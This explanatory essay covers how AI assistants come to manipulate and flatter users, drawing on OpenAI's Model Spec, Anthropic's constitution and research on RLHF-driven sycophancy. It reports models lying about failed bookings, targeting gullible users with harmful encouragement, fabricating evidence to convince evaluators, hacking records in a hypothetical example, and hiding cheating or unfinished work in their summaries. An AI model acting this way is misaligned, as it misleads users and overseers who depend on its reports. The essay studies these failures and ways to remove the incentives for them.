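More detailed warnings can help. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that named the chatbot's tactics during the conversation, highlighted the wording and explained what incentive each tactic might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface. This is good evidence for warnings from an independent source. But the chatbot never disclosed its own interest,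 so the experiment doesn't show how well a disclosure like the sentence about the shop's earnings would work.

### Corrections, requests and warmth

Suppose the shopper believes that nobody can edit video on a laptop that costs less than £1,000. She hasn't asked whether this is true, but the belief will cost her money, and if asked, she would surely say she wants to know. Correcting it is therefore part of serving her immediate intent. The assistant persuades her rationally if it shows her the editing program's requirements beside the specifications of the £900 laptop, but it manipulates her if it tells her that everyone laughs at people who think this, even though her new belief is true.

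A narrow assistant can leave a false belief uncorrected if it has no bearing on the request, such as the shopper's remark that Napoleon was unusually short. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that when a theory without factual support does come up, a model may explain that it is unsupported, but should not condemn it wholesale or try to persuade the user. DeepMind's broad definition of persuasion includes any explanation meant to change a belief, so the rule makes most sense as one against continuing to argue after giving the evidence.

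Users sometimes ask to be persuaded. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should argue for taxes, and OpenAI treats a refusal as a failure. The user has chosen the aim and knows the arguments will be one-sided, so he isn't misled when they are. His request doesn't cover invented statistics, because someone who wants the best case for taxes presumably wants a true one.

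A user can also ask to be influenced in a particular way. Suppose she asks an assistant to make her feel guilty whenever she skips the gym. The resulting messages are not manipulative if manipulation has to be covert, but they might be if it means bypassing someone's reason, although she used her own judgement in asking for them. Much depends on what she agreed to. The assistant can remind her of the promise she made to her running partner, but it shouldn't tell her that he is upset unless he is. If she tells it to stop, her earlier request no longer justifies making her feel guilty.

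Warmth that builds reliance is hard to classify under any of the definitions. Imagine a user who talks to an assistant every evening because it is kind and always available. No single message is false or puts pressure on her, and she enjoys the conversations, but over a year she sees less of her friends. An OpenAI rule from October 2025 bars the company's models from relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human ones. If a user mentions feeling lonely, the assistant may sympathize and offer to talk, but it must not say that talking to her makes it happy or that it wishes it could hold her.

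Those forbidden lines are easy to criticise because they suggest feelings the assistant may not have. Ordinary kindness is harder to judge, and the incentive behind it matters more than the wording. Suppose the user writes that she can't talk tonight because she is meeting a friend. An assistant that serves her will wish her a good evening. An assistant whose training rewarded long conversations might reply just as warmly, but in a way that makes her reluctant to leave. If it does this regularly, it meets Carroll and colleagues' definition of manipulation. Article 5 might also apply, because a year of isolation could be significant harm, but a prosecutor would have to identify a manipulative technique in messages that each look innocent.

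### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers have to turn these distinctions into standards they can train and test models on. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024 and revised it in February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) lists avoiding "steering users with an agenda" among the aims of that revision. The October 2025 version forbids models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and describes steering as including psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints.

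Instructions to a model can conflict, so OpenAI ranks them in a *chain of command*:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override during a conversation.
2. System rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by type of user.
3. Instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on the model. The laptop shop is one.
4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, which context alone can override. If a user asks for a realistic pirate, for example, the model may swear.

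OpenAI also assigns one of these levels to each of its own principles. The rule against lying is a user-level default. It covers false statements, including white lies, and the deliberate withholding of information that would materially change what the user understands. For example, a model should not assure a user who cheated on his girlfriend that she will forgive him. An explicit instruction from OpenAI, a developer or the user can override the rule, but hints and context cannot. A user can ask for made-up statistics for a satirical article. In a more troubling example, a developer has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to hide this, so the model should say it isn't sure when a user asks about it.

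OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) justifies this arrangement on the grounds that truthfulness and objectivity should not change with the tone of a conversation, and that requiring an explicit instruction for a different factual stance keeps the change visible. The change is visible to whoever gives the instruction, but not always to the user. A shopper, for example, usually cannot see what a shop has told its assistant.

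OpenAI's root rule "No other objectives" allows models to pursue only goals that follow from the instructions that apply to them. They must not pursue revenue for OpenAI, try to preserve themselves, or appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. In one example, a ChatGPT user on the free plan is short of money and wonders whether to upgrade. He mostly wants coding hints and help with emails, so the model should compare the plans and tell him that the free one may be enough. In its 2026 account, OpenAI also describes the rule as a commitment about its own intentions. It intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help the user.

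The same rule excludes broader goals, including OpenAI's own mission of benefiting humanity, which the company does not want its models to pursue autonomously. If a model chose which instructions to obey based on what it thought was good for society, OpenAI would be in the position of judging morality for everyone. A model can consider the mission when the Spec is ambiguous, but may not act on it directly. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to individual users. A model should think about how to help with a user's long-term goals, but if the user is having trouble with a colleague, it may suggest what to say and must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

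This is close to narrow alignment but differs in two ways. First, OpenAI tells its models to assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing. A strictly narrow system would assume this only as far as it helped to interpret the request.

The other difference is that developers outrank users, which affects the four laptop replies. The full comparison and the open recommendation comply with the Spec. The selected facts and the invented shortage break the default against misleading users, so the assistant should not produce them unprompted. But the shop could try to override that default. Its sales target is not the model's own agenda, and the ban on pursuing revenue names only OpenAI and other providers of language models. OpenAI also explicitly lets a shop tell its assistant not to mention competitors' products.

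OpenAI relies on other safeguards to stop a shop that goes further. It promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and a developer who uses a model to mislead people may break its usage policies and lose access. These safeguards depend on OpenAI noticing the shop's conduct, whereas a root rule would require the model itself to refuse.

OpenAI has revised the Spec since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in December 2025 added principles for users under 18. An update on August 18, 2026 added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. It also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to cases like the shopper's mistaken belief about cheap laptops.

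### How closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe the company's attempt to measure the gap. They divided the Spec into 225 specific requirements and tested them with 596 short conversations, each with a note on what compliance would mean in that case. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

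| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The rise from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 models is too large to be chance, although Guo and Wolfe note that part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be chance, since the test used only 596 conversations. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Spec in 87% of them and broke it in the other 77 or so.

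These figures are weak evidence about manipulation. Guo and Wolfe report no separate score for it, and such a score would be unreliable because the test averages fewer than three conversations per requirement. The test uses simple, everyday text conversations with no attempts to trick the model. It also counts a rare but serious failure the same as a trivial one. OpenAI used its own models to help write the conversations and to grade the replies, though researchers reviewed every conversation and checked the grading notes against human judgements. The test therefore shows general progress in following the Spec, but it doesn't show how an assistant would behave if a shop pressed it to sell.

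### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values that the company wants its model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It relies more on explaining reasons than on ranking rules. To be helpful, Claude should attend to five things:

- Immediate desires: what the person wants from this exchange, taken neither too literally nor too liberally.
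- Final goals: the purpose behind the request. A programmer who asks for help with one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them.
- Background standards: requirements that the person would not think to state, such as keeping to the programming language already in use.
- Autonomy: the person's right to decide matters within their own life. If the programmer wants a fix that Claude thinks unwise, Claude can object and should then do it her way.
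- Wellbeing: the person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests.

Anthropic's example of a user's "final goals" concerns the program she is working on today, not her plans for life. Together with her immediate desires and background standards, final goals in this sense are roughly what narrow alignment calls immediate intent. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about the user's wellbeing, which goes beyond immediate intent, but without being paternalistic. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

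Anthropic's position on manipulation is close to DeepMind's. Anthropic says Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which resembles Noggle's condition that an emotion should fit the facts. Anthropic adds that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The invented shortage fails this test because it would stop working if the assistant explained that it had made up the figure to hurry the shopper. The test is less useful for a system that has learned to regard pressure as normal, because it would have no discomfort to notice.

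Anthropic is also stricter than OpenAI about what a business can instruct. It wants Claude to avoid even white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements, and describes honesty as close to an absolute rule. A business may limit Claude to its own products or have it decline certain questions, but may not turn it against the users it serves. False urgency is one of Anthropic's examples of manipulation that no business can order. The shop could therefore tell Claude not to compare laptops at all, but Claude should then tell the shopper that it can't help with that, so she can ask elsewhere. The shop could not have Claude present the selected facts as a full comparison. If the shopper learns that the £900 laptop is enough and still prefers the £1,400 one, Claude should help her buy it.

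## Why does training on human approval produce flattery and misleading answers?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to be candid, but RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of the wrong ones. They may prefer a pleasing answer even when they could see what is wrong with it. This encourages *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. In other cases, people would reject an answer if they could see the problem with it, but they can't, so a model can win their approval by hiding the problem. Giving people more evidence helps them catch hidden errors but does much less to reduce flattery.

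### Why flattery wins comparisons

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether her report is ready for her board. A candid answer is that her main recommendation comes on page nine, where the board will probably miss it. A flattering answer is that the report is clear and persuasive. On a scale from 0 to 10, the candid answer is worth 8 to her, because it lets her fix the report, and the flattering one is worth 3. But criticism stings, so she rates the candid answer 6 and the flattering one 8.

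Reward models usually rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, the formula that OpenAI used for InstructGPT to turn the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. If the user's ratings serve as the scores, the chance that the flattering answer wins a comparison is:

1 / (1 + e^−(8 − 6)) ≈ 0.88

What the answers are worth to her does not enter the formula. Collecting more comparisons would only measure the 88% more precisely.

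The next stage of RLHF changes how often the model gives each answer. If *β* is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(score/*β*)

A 2-point lead therefore multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(2/*β*). If the model flattered the user 20% of the time before RLHF, the results are:

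| | Before RLHF | After RLHF, *β* = 1 | After RLHF, *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 20% | 65% | 93% |
| Average rating | 6.4 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Average value to the user | 7.0 | 4.8 | 3.3 |

A developer who watched only the ratings would think the model was improving. Even a weak preference for flattery can have the same effect as a strong one, because a lead of 0.2 points has the same effect as a lead of 2 points if the penalty is a tenth as strong.

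It is less certain how much real sycophancy comes from this process. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that models may also learn sycophancy from their pretraining data. According to Anthropic, leading models are known to exploit biases in reward models, which contributes to sycophancy. Developers also combine several reward signals, some of which favour candour, so how sycophantic a model becomes depends on the balance between them.

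### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI upset this balance in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it began withdrawing three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's reward signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and also changed the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

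A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid answer 2 points higher than the flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer leads by:

2(1 − *w*) − 3*w* = 2 − 5*w*

Training favours candour when *w* is below 0.4 and flattery when it is above 0.4. OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights, but a modest change could have had a large effect if the signals were already nearly balanced.

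OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so flattery would raise a model's results for much the same reason that the new reward signal had encouraged it in training.

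In its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company had already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

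This is strong evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment in which it retrained the model without that signal. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The model's hidden instructions may also have contributed. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could have encouraged flattery. OpenAI's first step was to rewrite those instructions to reduce the harm while it prepared to restore the old version.

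### What flattery does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often language models endorse bad behaviour and how this affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

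The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins "unfortunate".

The human endorsement rate for these posts is 0% because of how the researchers selected them, so the gap of 51 points doesn't apply to ordinary requests for advice. In replies that clearly took a side, the models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The median model took a clear side on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 actions, so endorsements probably made up about a tenth of all its replies.

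To study the effects on people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of an endorsing reply, compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7:

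| | Imagined conflicts (804 people) | Imagined conflicts (801 people) | Real conflicts (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received an endorsing reply were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, but they thought they had received better advice. They resemble the user who gives the flattering answer about her report an 8. The ratings differ by less than a point, but training can amplify a difference that small.

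Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human-like voice and others in a neutral one, and found no significant difference in how far they swayed people's judgement, so a friendly style does not explain the result. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI system rather than a person, but an endorsing reply still influenced them just as much. They often described the endorsing chatbots as "objective" or "fair". One possible explanation for the harm is that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see the conflict.

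The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They also measured people's intentions after a single exchange rather than their later behaviour. In the real conflicts, no independent judge had decided who was at fault, and some participants may have had little to apologise for. The evidence about ratings is stronger because it doesn't depend on who was right. People preferred the replies that endorsed them in all three experiments.

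### Learning whom to manipulate

Some users would rather hear criticism than flattery, so a model that flattered everyone would lose their approval. A model that could tell users apart could keep it by flattering only the users who like flattery. Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback could produce this selective behaviour.

The researchers began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all the scenarios. These covered therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice about risky choices and political questions. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards replies that got good feedback and away from those that got bad feedback.

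At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, and to agree with extreme political views. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour.

The assumption that everyone rewards bad behaviour is especially unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of susceptible users to 2%. They gave these users backgrounds implying they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It learned to tell the two groups apart even when the backgrounds did not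 mention gullibility.

Simple arithmetic explains the incentive. Suppose that 2% of users give a thumbs-up only to encouragement and 98% give one only to sound advice:

| What the model does | Thumbs-up from all users | Thumbs-up from susceptible users |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98% | 0% |
| Encourages everyone | 2% | 100% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 100% | 100% |

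Switching from sound advice for everyone to selective encouragement raises overall approval by only two points, which a developer could easily mistake for a small improvement in quality. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change because they seldom include the kind of user the model had learned to target.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes endorsed deceiving users for their own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so this doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But it suggests that training on approval can lead a model to write as if it knows what is best for the user, even though nobody trained it to do so.

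The main limitation is that all the users were simulated. In the scenarios about risky choices, the researchers also made the harmful action turn out well for the user in the short term, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue that the result still matters if even a small share of real users gives this kind of feedback.

Evidence since 2024 supports parts of their account. Cheng and colleagues found that real people give higher ratings to replies that endorse them, and OpenAI believes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make a widely used model more sycophantic. Neither case shows a model singling out susceptible users, so the evidence for that behavior still comes from simulations. Memory makes such targeting more plausible because a model with notes about a user's character has the kind of information it would need.

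### When the judge cannot see the error

In the booking scenario, the assistant used a booking tool that users could not see, and the tool returned an error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error and a thumbs-up when it told them that the booking had succeeded. The assistant learned to lie about the booking, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk users out of the trip. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but more often talked users out of booking.

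Dragan gives a similar hypothetical example in which a user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the restaurant's records and replaces another customer's name with hers. She sees her reservation and gives a thumbs-up, which she would not do if she knew how the system got it.

Both examples illustrate the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that Christiano founded, set out in 2021. The problem is how to train a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. Suppose a developer wants a booking assistant that reports what it knows, but rewards it whenever its report matches what the user believes. Another possible assistant predicts what the user would believe from the evidence she can see, and tells her that. In 100 bookings, the two might behave as follows:

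| Outcome | What the user sees | Assistant that reports what it knows | Assistant that predicts the user's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bookings succeed | A confirmation | "Booked" | "Booked" |
| 30 bookings fail | An error message | "Failed" | "Failed" |
| 10 bookings fail | No sign of a problem | "Failed" | "Booked" |

In the first 90 cases the user judges correctly, so both assistants give the same answers and earn the same reward. The developer can't tell from training on these cases which assistant she has. When the ten hidden failures are added, the user marks the true reports as wrong because she believes those bookings succeeded. The assistant that reports what it knows therefore scores 90, and the other scores 100.

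Training won't necessarily produce the assistant that predicts beliefs. If the developer leaves out the hidden failures, the result depends on which habit the network learns more easily. Pretraining gives a model plenty of practice at predicting what people will believe and write, which may favour that habit. But reporting the tool's result is a simple rule in this case, and a model that learned it from 90 visible outcomes might well apply it to the other ten. For bookings, the developer can also check the outcome herself. The problem is hardest when a model knows something that nobody else can establish, such as whether a complicated research result will hold up.

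The assistant must also have the information. If the tool had returned a false confirmation, an assistant that repeated it would be mistaken. Dragan argues that this difference affects how easily people can correct a system. A system that wrongly thinks people approve of its goal has no reason to hide what it is doing, so people will have many chances to notice. If it knows they would object, it can pursue the goal on a large scale only by concealing it.

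### Wrong answers that convince people

In an experiment with human evaluators, standard RLHF appeared to make models more misleading. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

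For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For the programs, people in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests, so the researchers based the reward on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

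Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators also approved more wrong answers, as a comparison on problems that the models got wrong both before and after training shows:

| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
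| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the evidence was more convincing after RLHF. In one case, the model supported its wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent. Incorrect programs also became harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the answers produced after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

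Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code and reported them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. The question-answering model saw a heavily shortened passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases lacked the text needed to work out the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

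They then reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it still did not fall as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it may not be the only reason the original model became misleading.

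The original experiment's first author replied that showing the reward model only part of the passage followed earlier research, in which human judges had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help in deciding which arguments were correct. They also found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations.

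Their criticism changes what the experiment shows. The human evaluators did approve more wrong answers, but the question-answering models had learned from a reward that could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Such a model can improve its score by becoming more persuasive, but has almost no chance of doing so by becoming more accurate. The result supports the worry about judges who cannot see errors, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF puts judges in that position. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in products that learned from their users.

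The experiment also tested a method for detecting wrong programs from a model's internal activity. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but did little better than chance on the RLHF model. One possible reason is that the RLHF model's internal activity often contained no sign of the errors for the method to detect.

### Overselling unfinished work

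Since then, assistants have taken on projects that last for hours, and their users often see little more than a final summary. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes in detail his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that on large tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped difficult parts, claimed to have finished and played down problems.

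In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling tasks that run at the same time. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. Its summary said the old functions were kept for compatibility and did not make clear that the conversion was unfinished. When he asked whether it had made the change, it replied that it had not.

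In another case, a model ran a script to set up some computers, got error messages and still reported that the job was done. He also had a model merge several approaches to a problem, one of which scored well only because it cheated. The model's summary did not mention the cheating, but the model identified it as soon as he asked. Having another copy of the model review the work helped, but the reviewers sometimes accepted the misleading summaries, especially if he had not told them what kind of cheating to look for.

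He suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Such grading could reward overselling. For example, suppose a model loses 1 point if it admits that it skipped part of a task, and 3 points if it conceals this and the grader finds out. If the grader finds out with probability *c*, concealment loses 3*c* points on average, so it scores better than admission whenever *c* is below one third. Automatic tests might catch a missing function 95% of the time, so concealing it would lose 2.85 points on average. If a grader catches a weak argument in a long research report only 10% of the time, concealing it would lose 0.3 points on average, compared with 1 point for admitting it.

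This explanation fits the pattern he describes, but his evidence is personal experience. He often gave the models tasks at the limit of their ability and left them to work alone for long periods, which he acknowledges makes such problems more common. He also says it was often hard to tell whether a model was misleading him or just doing poor work. Some of the early stopping may have come from limits on how much text a model can process at once. Opus 4.5 often declared a task complete just before reaching its limit, while Opus 4.6, which has a much higher limit, left tasks badly incomplete less often.

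Because the models readily admit the truth, these cases are easier than the hardest form of eliciting latent knowledge. The follow-up questions that Evans and colleagues recommend would have exposed many of the problems. The models seldom stated an obvious falsehood. They misled mostly through emphasis and omission, which MASK does not measure.

Anthropic's published assessments are more favourable, and the company describes a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned release "on essentially every dimension we can measure". But Redwood's researcher notes that in Anthropic's tests the model still cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. These tests were systematic, but they measured a different behaviour. An evaluator who knows that a task is impossible can recognise a false success immediately, whereas a user may need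 days to find out what is missing from a long research report.

Both assessments may be accurate, because Anthropic's tests and the researcher's projects cover different work. He also suspects that Anthropic has tuned its models to its own measures and may have commercial reasons to understate the problem, but he offers no direct evidence. To settle this, someone would have to compare models' summaries with expert checks of the finished work, on tasks that get harder as the models improve. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about what counts as good work.

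## How can training and design remove the reason to manipulate?

Developers can penalise a model for flattering users or hiding its failures only when somebody notices. Researchers have therefore looked for training methods and designs under which manipulation earns no reward even when it goes unnoticed. When a model learns from approval, its answer changes what the user believes, and her beliefs determine her rating. A developer can try to break that chain by asking for the rating later, changing which rewards count, or scoring answers that nobody has read.

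### Rating answers after the consequences

A user who rates advice as soon as she gets it is partly rating her own forecast of how things will turn out, and the advice has just shaped that forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed collecting the rating later. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which works as follows:

1. A user talks to the assistant.
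2. She makes a decision, such as which product to buy.
3. A second model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets her needs.
4. An evaluator rates the conversation in the light of this outcome, and the developer trains the assistant on the ratings as in ordinary RLHF.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. On the study's scale, a suitable television is worth up to 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant falsely tells her that one model has 8K and she is 90% sure this is true, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If it tells her the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. An immediate rating therefore favours the lie, although once she has the television at home, the lie has left her with −1 instead of the 0 she would have had from the truth.

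In general, the two kinds of rating average the same values over different probabilities:

Value in foresight = Σ *b*(*s*) *U*(*s*)

Value in hindsight = Σ *P*(*s*) *U*(*s*)

Here *U*(*s*) is the value of her decision to her if the facts are *s*, *b*(*s*) is the probability she assigns to *s* after the conversation, and *P*(*s*) is the probability the simulator assigns to *s*. A misleading answer can raise the first total by changing *b*, but it cannot change *P* as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input. The assistant can still raise the second total by helping her decide well.

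Liang and colleagues tried this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The assistants were two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B played both the user and the simulator. When the researchers trained on immediate ratings, users' satisfaction rose while the real value of their decisions fell. In the shopping task, the real value fell below zero, and one trained model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the researchers trained on hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and real value rose.

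The researchers then ran a study with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of two assistants about the products, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
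|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned the outcome, so a developer looking only at satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer either. The benefit also carried over to other subjects to some extent. After training on shopping alone, the hindsight model averaged 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests, against 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings. It was only slightly less sycophantic, scoring 0.667 against 0.700, where lower is better.

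The study is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the shopping task suits the method unusually well. The outcome was a fact about a product, and participants judged whether it met a requirement the researchers had given them. Testing advice about a career change would mean simulating years of a person's life, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. They argue that an inaccurate simulator still gives the assistant no incentive to mislead users, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells them. That seems right, but the errors would still affect the advice. If the simulator assumed that most career changes work out, training would produce an assistant that recommended too many of them.

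Using real outcomes would avoid this problem. A shop could wait a month and see whether the customer returned her laptop. But this would be slow, and some customers would have to live with bad purchases while the assistant learned. An assistant that stayed in touch with the customer could also earn a better score by talking her out of the return.

### Rewarding each step on its own

A *multi-step reward hack* is a series of actions that together earn a reward the developer did not intend, such as selling a customer the wrong laptop and then talking her out of returning it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to remove the incentive for such plans.

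Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step *i* to increase the sum of current and future rewards:

*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

A reward that arrives late therefore strengthens the early actions that led to it. MONA trains the same action to increase only:

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

The second term, *A*ᵢ, is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the step led to. A model can still learn to take steps that are useful later, but only those the overseer expects to be useful.

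The researchers compared the two methods on a programming task with two steps. A model first wrote tests for a program, and a second model rewarded it for valid, correct tests. The first model then wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. The researchers deliberately did not reward the first model for writing tests that covered the whole problem.

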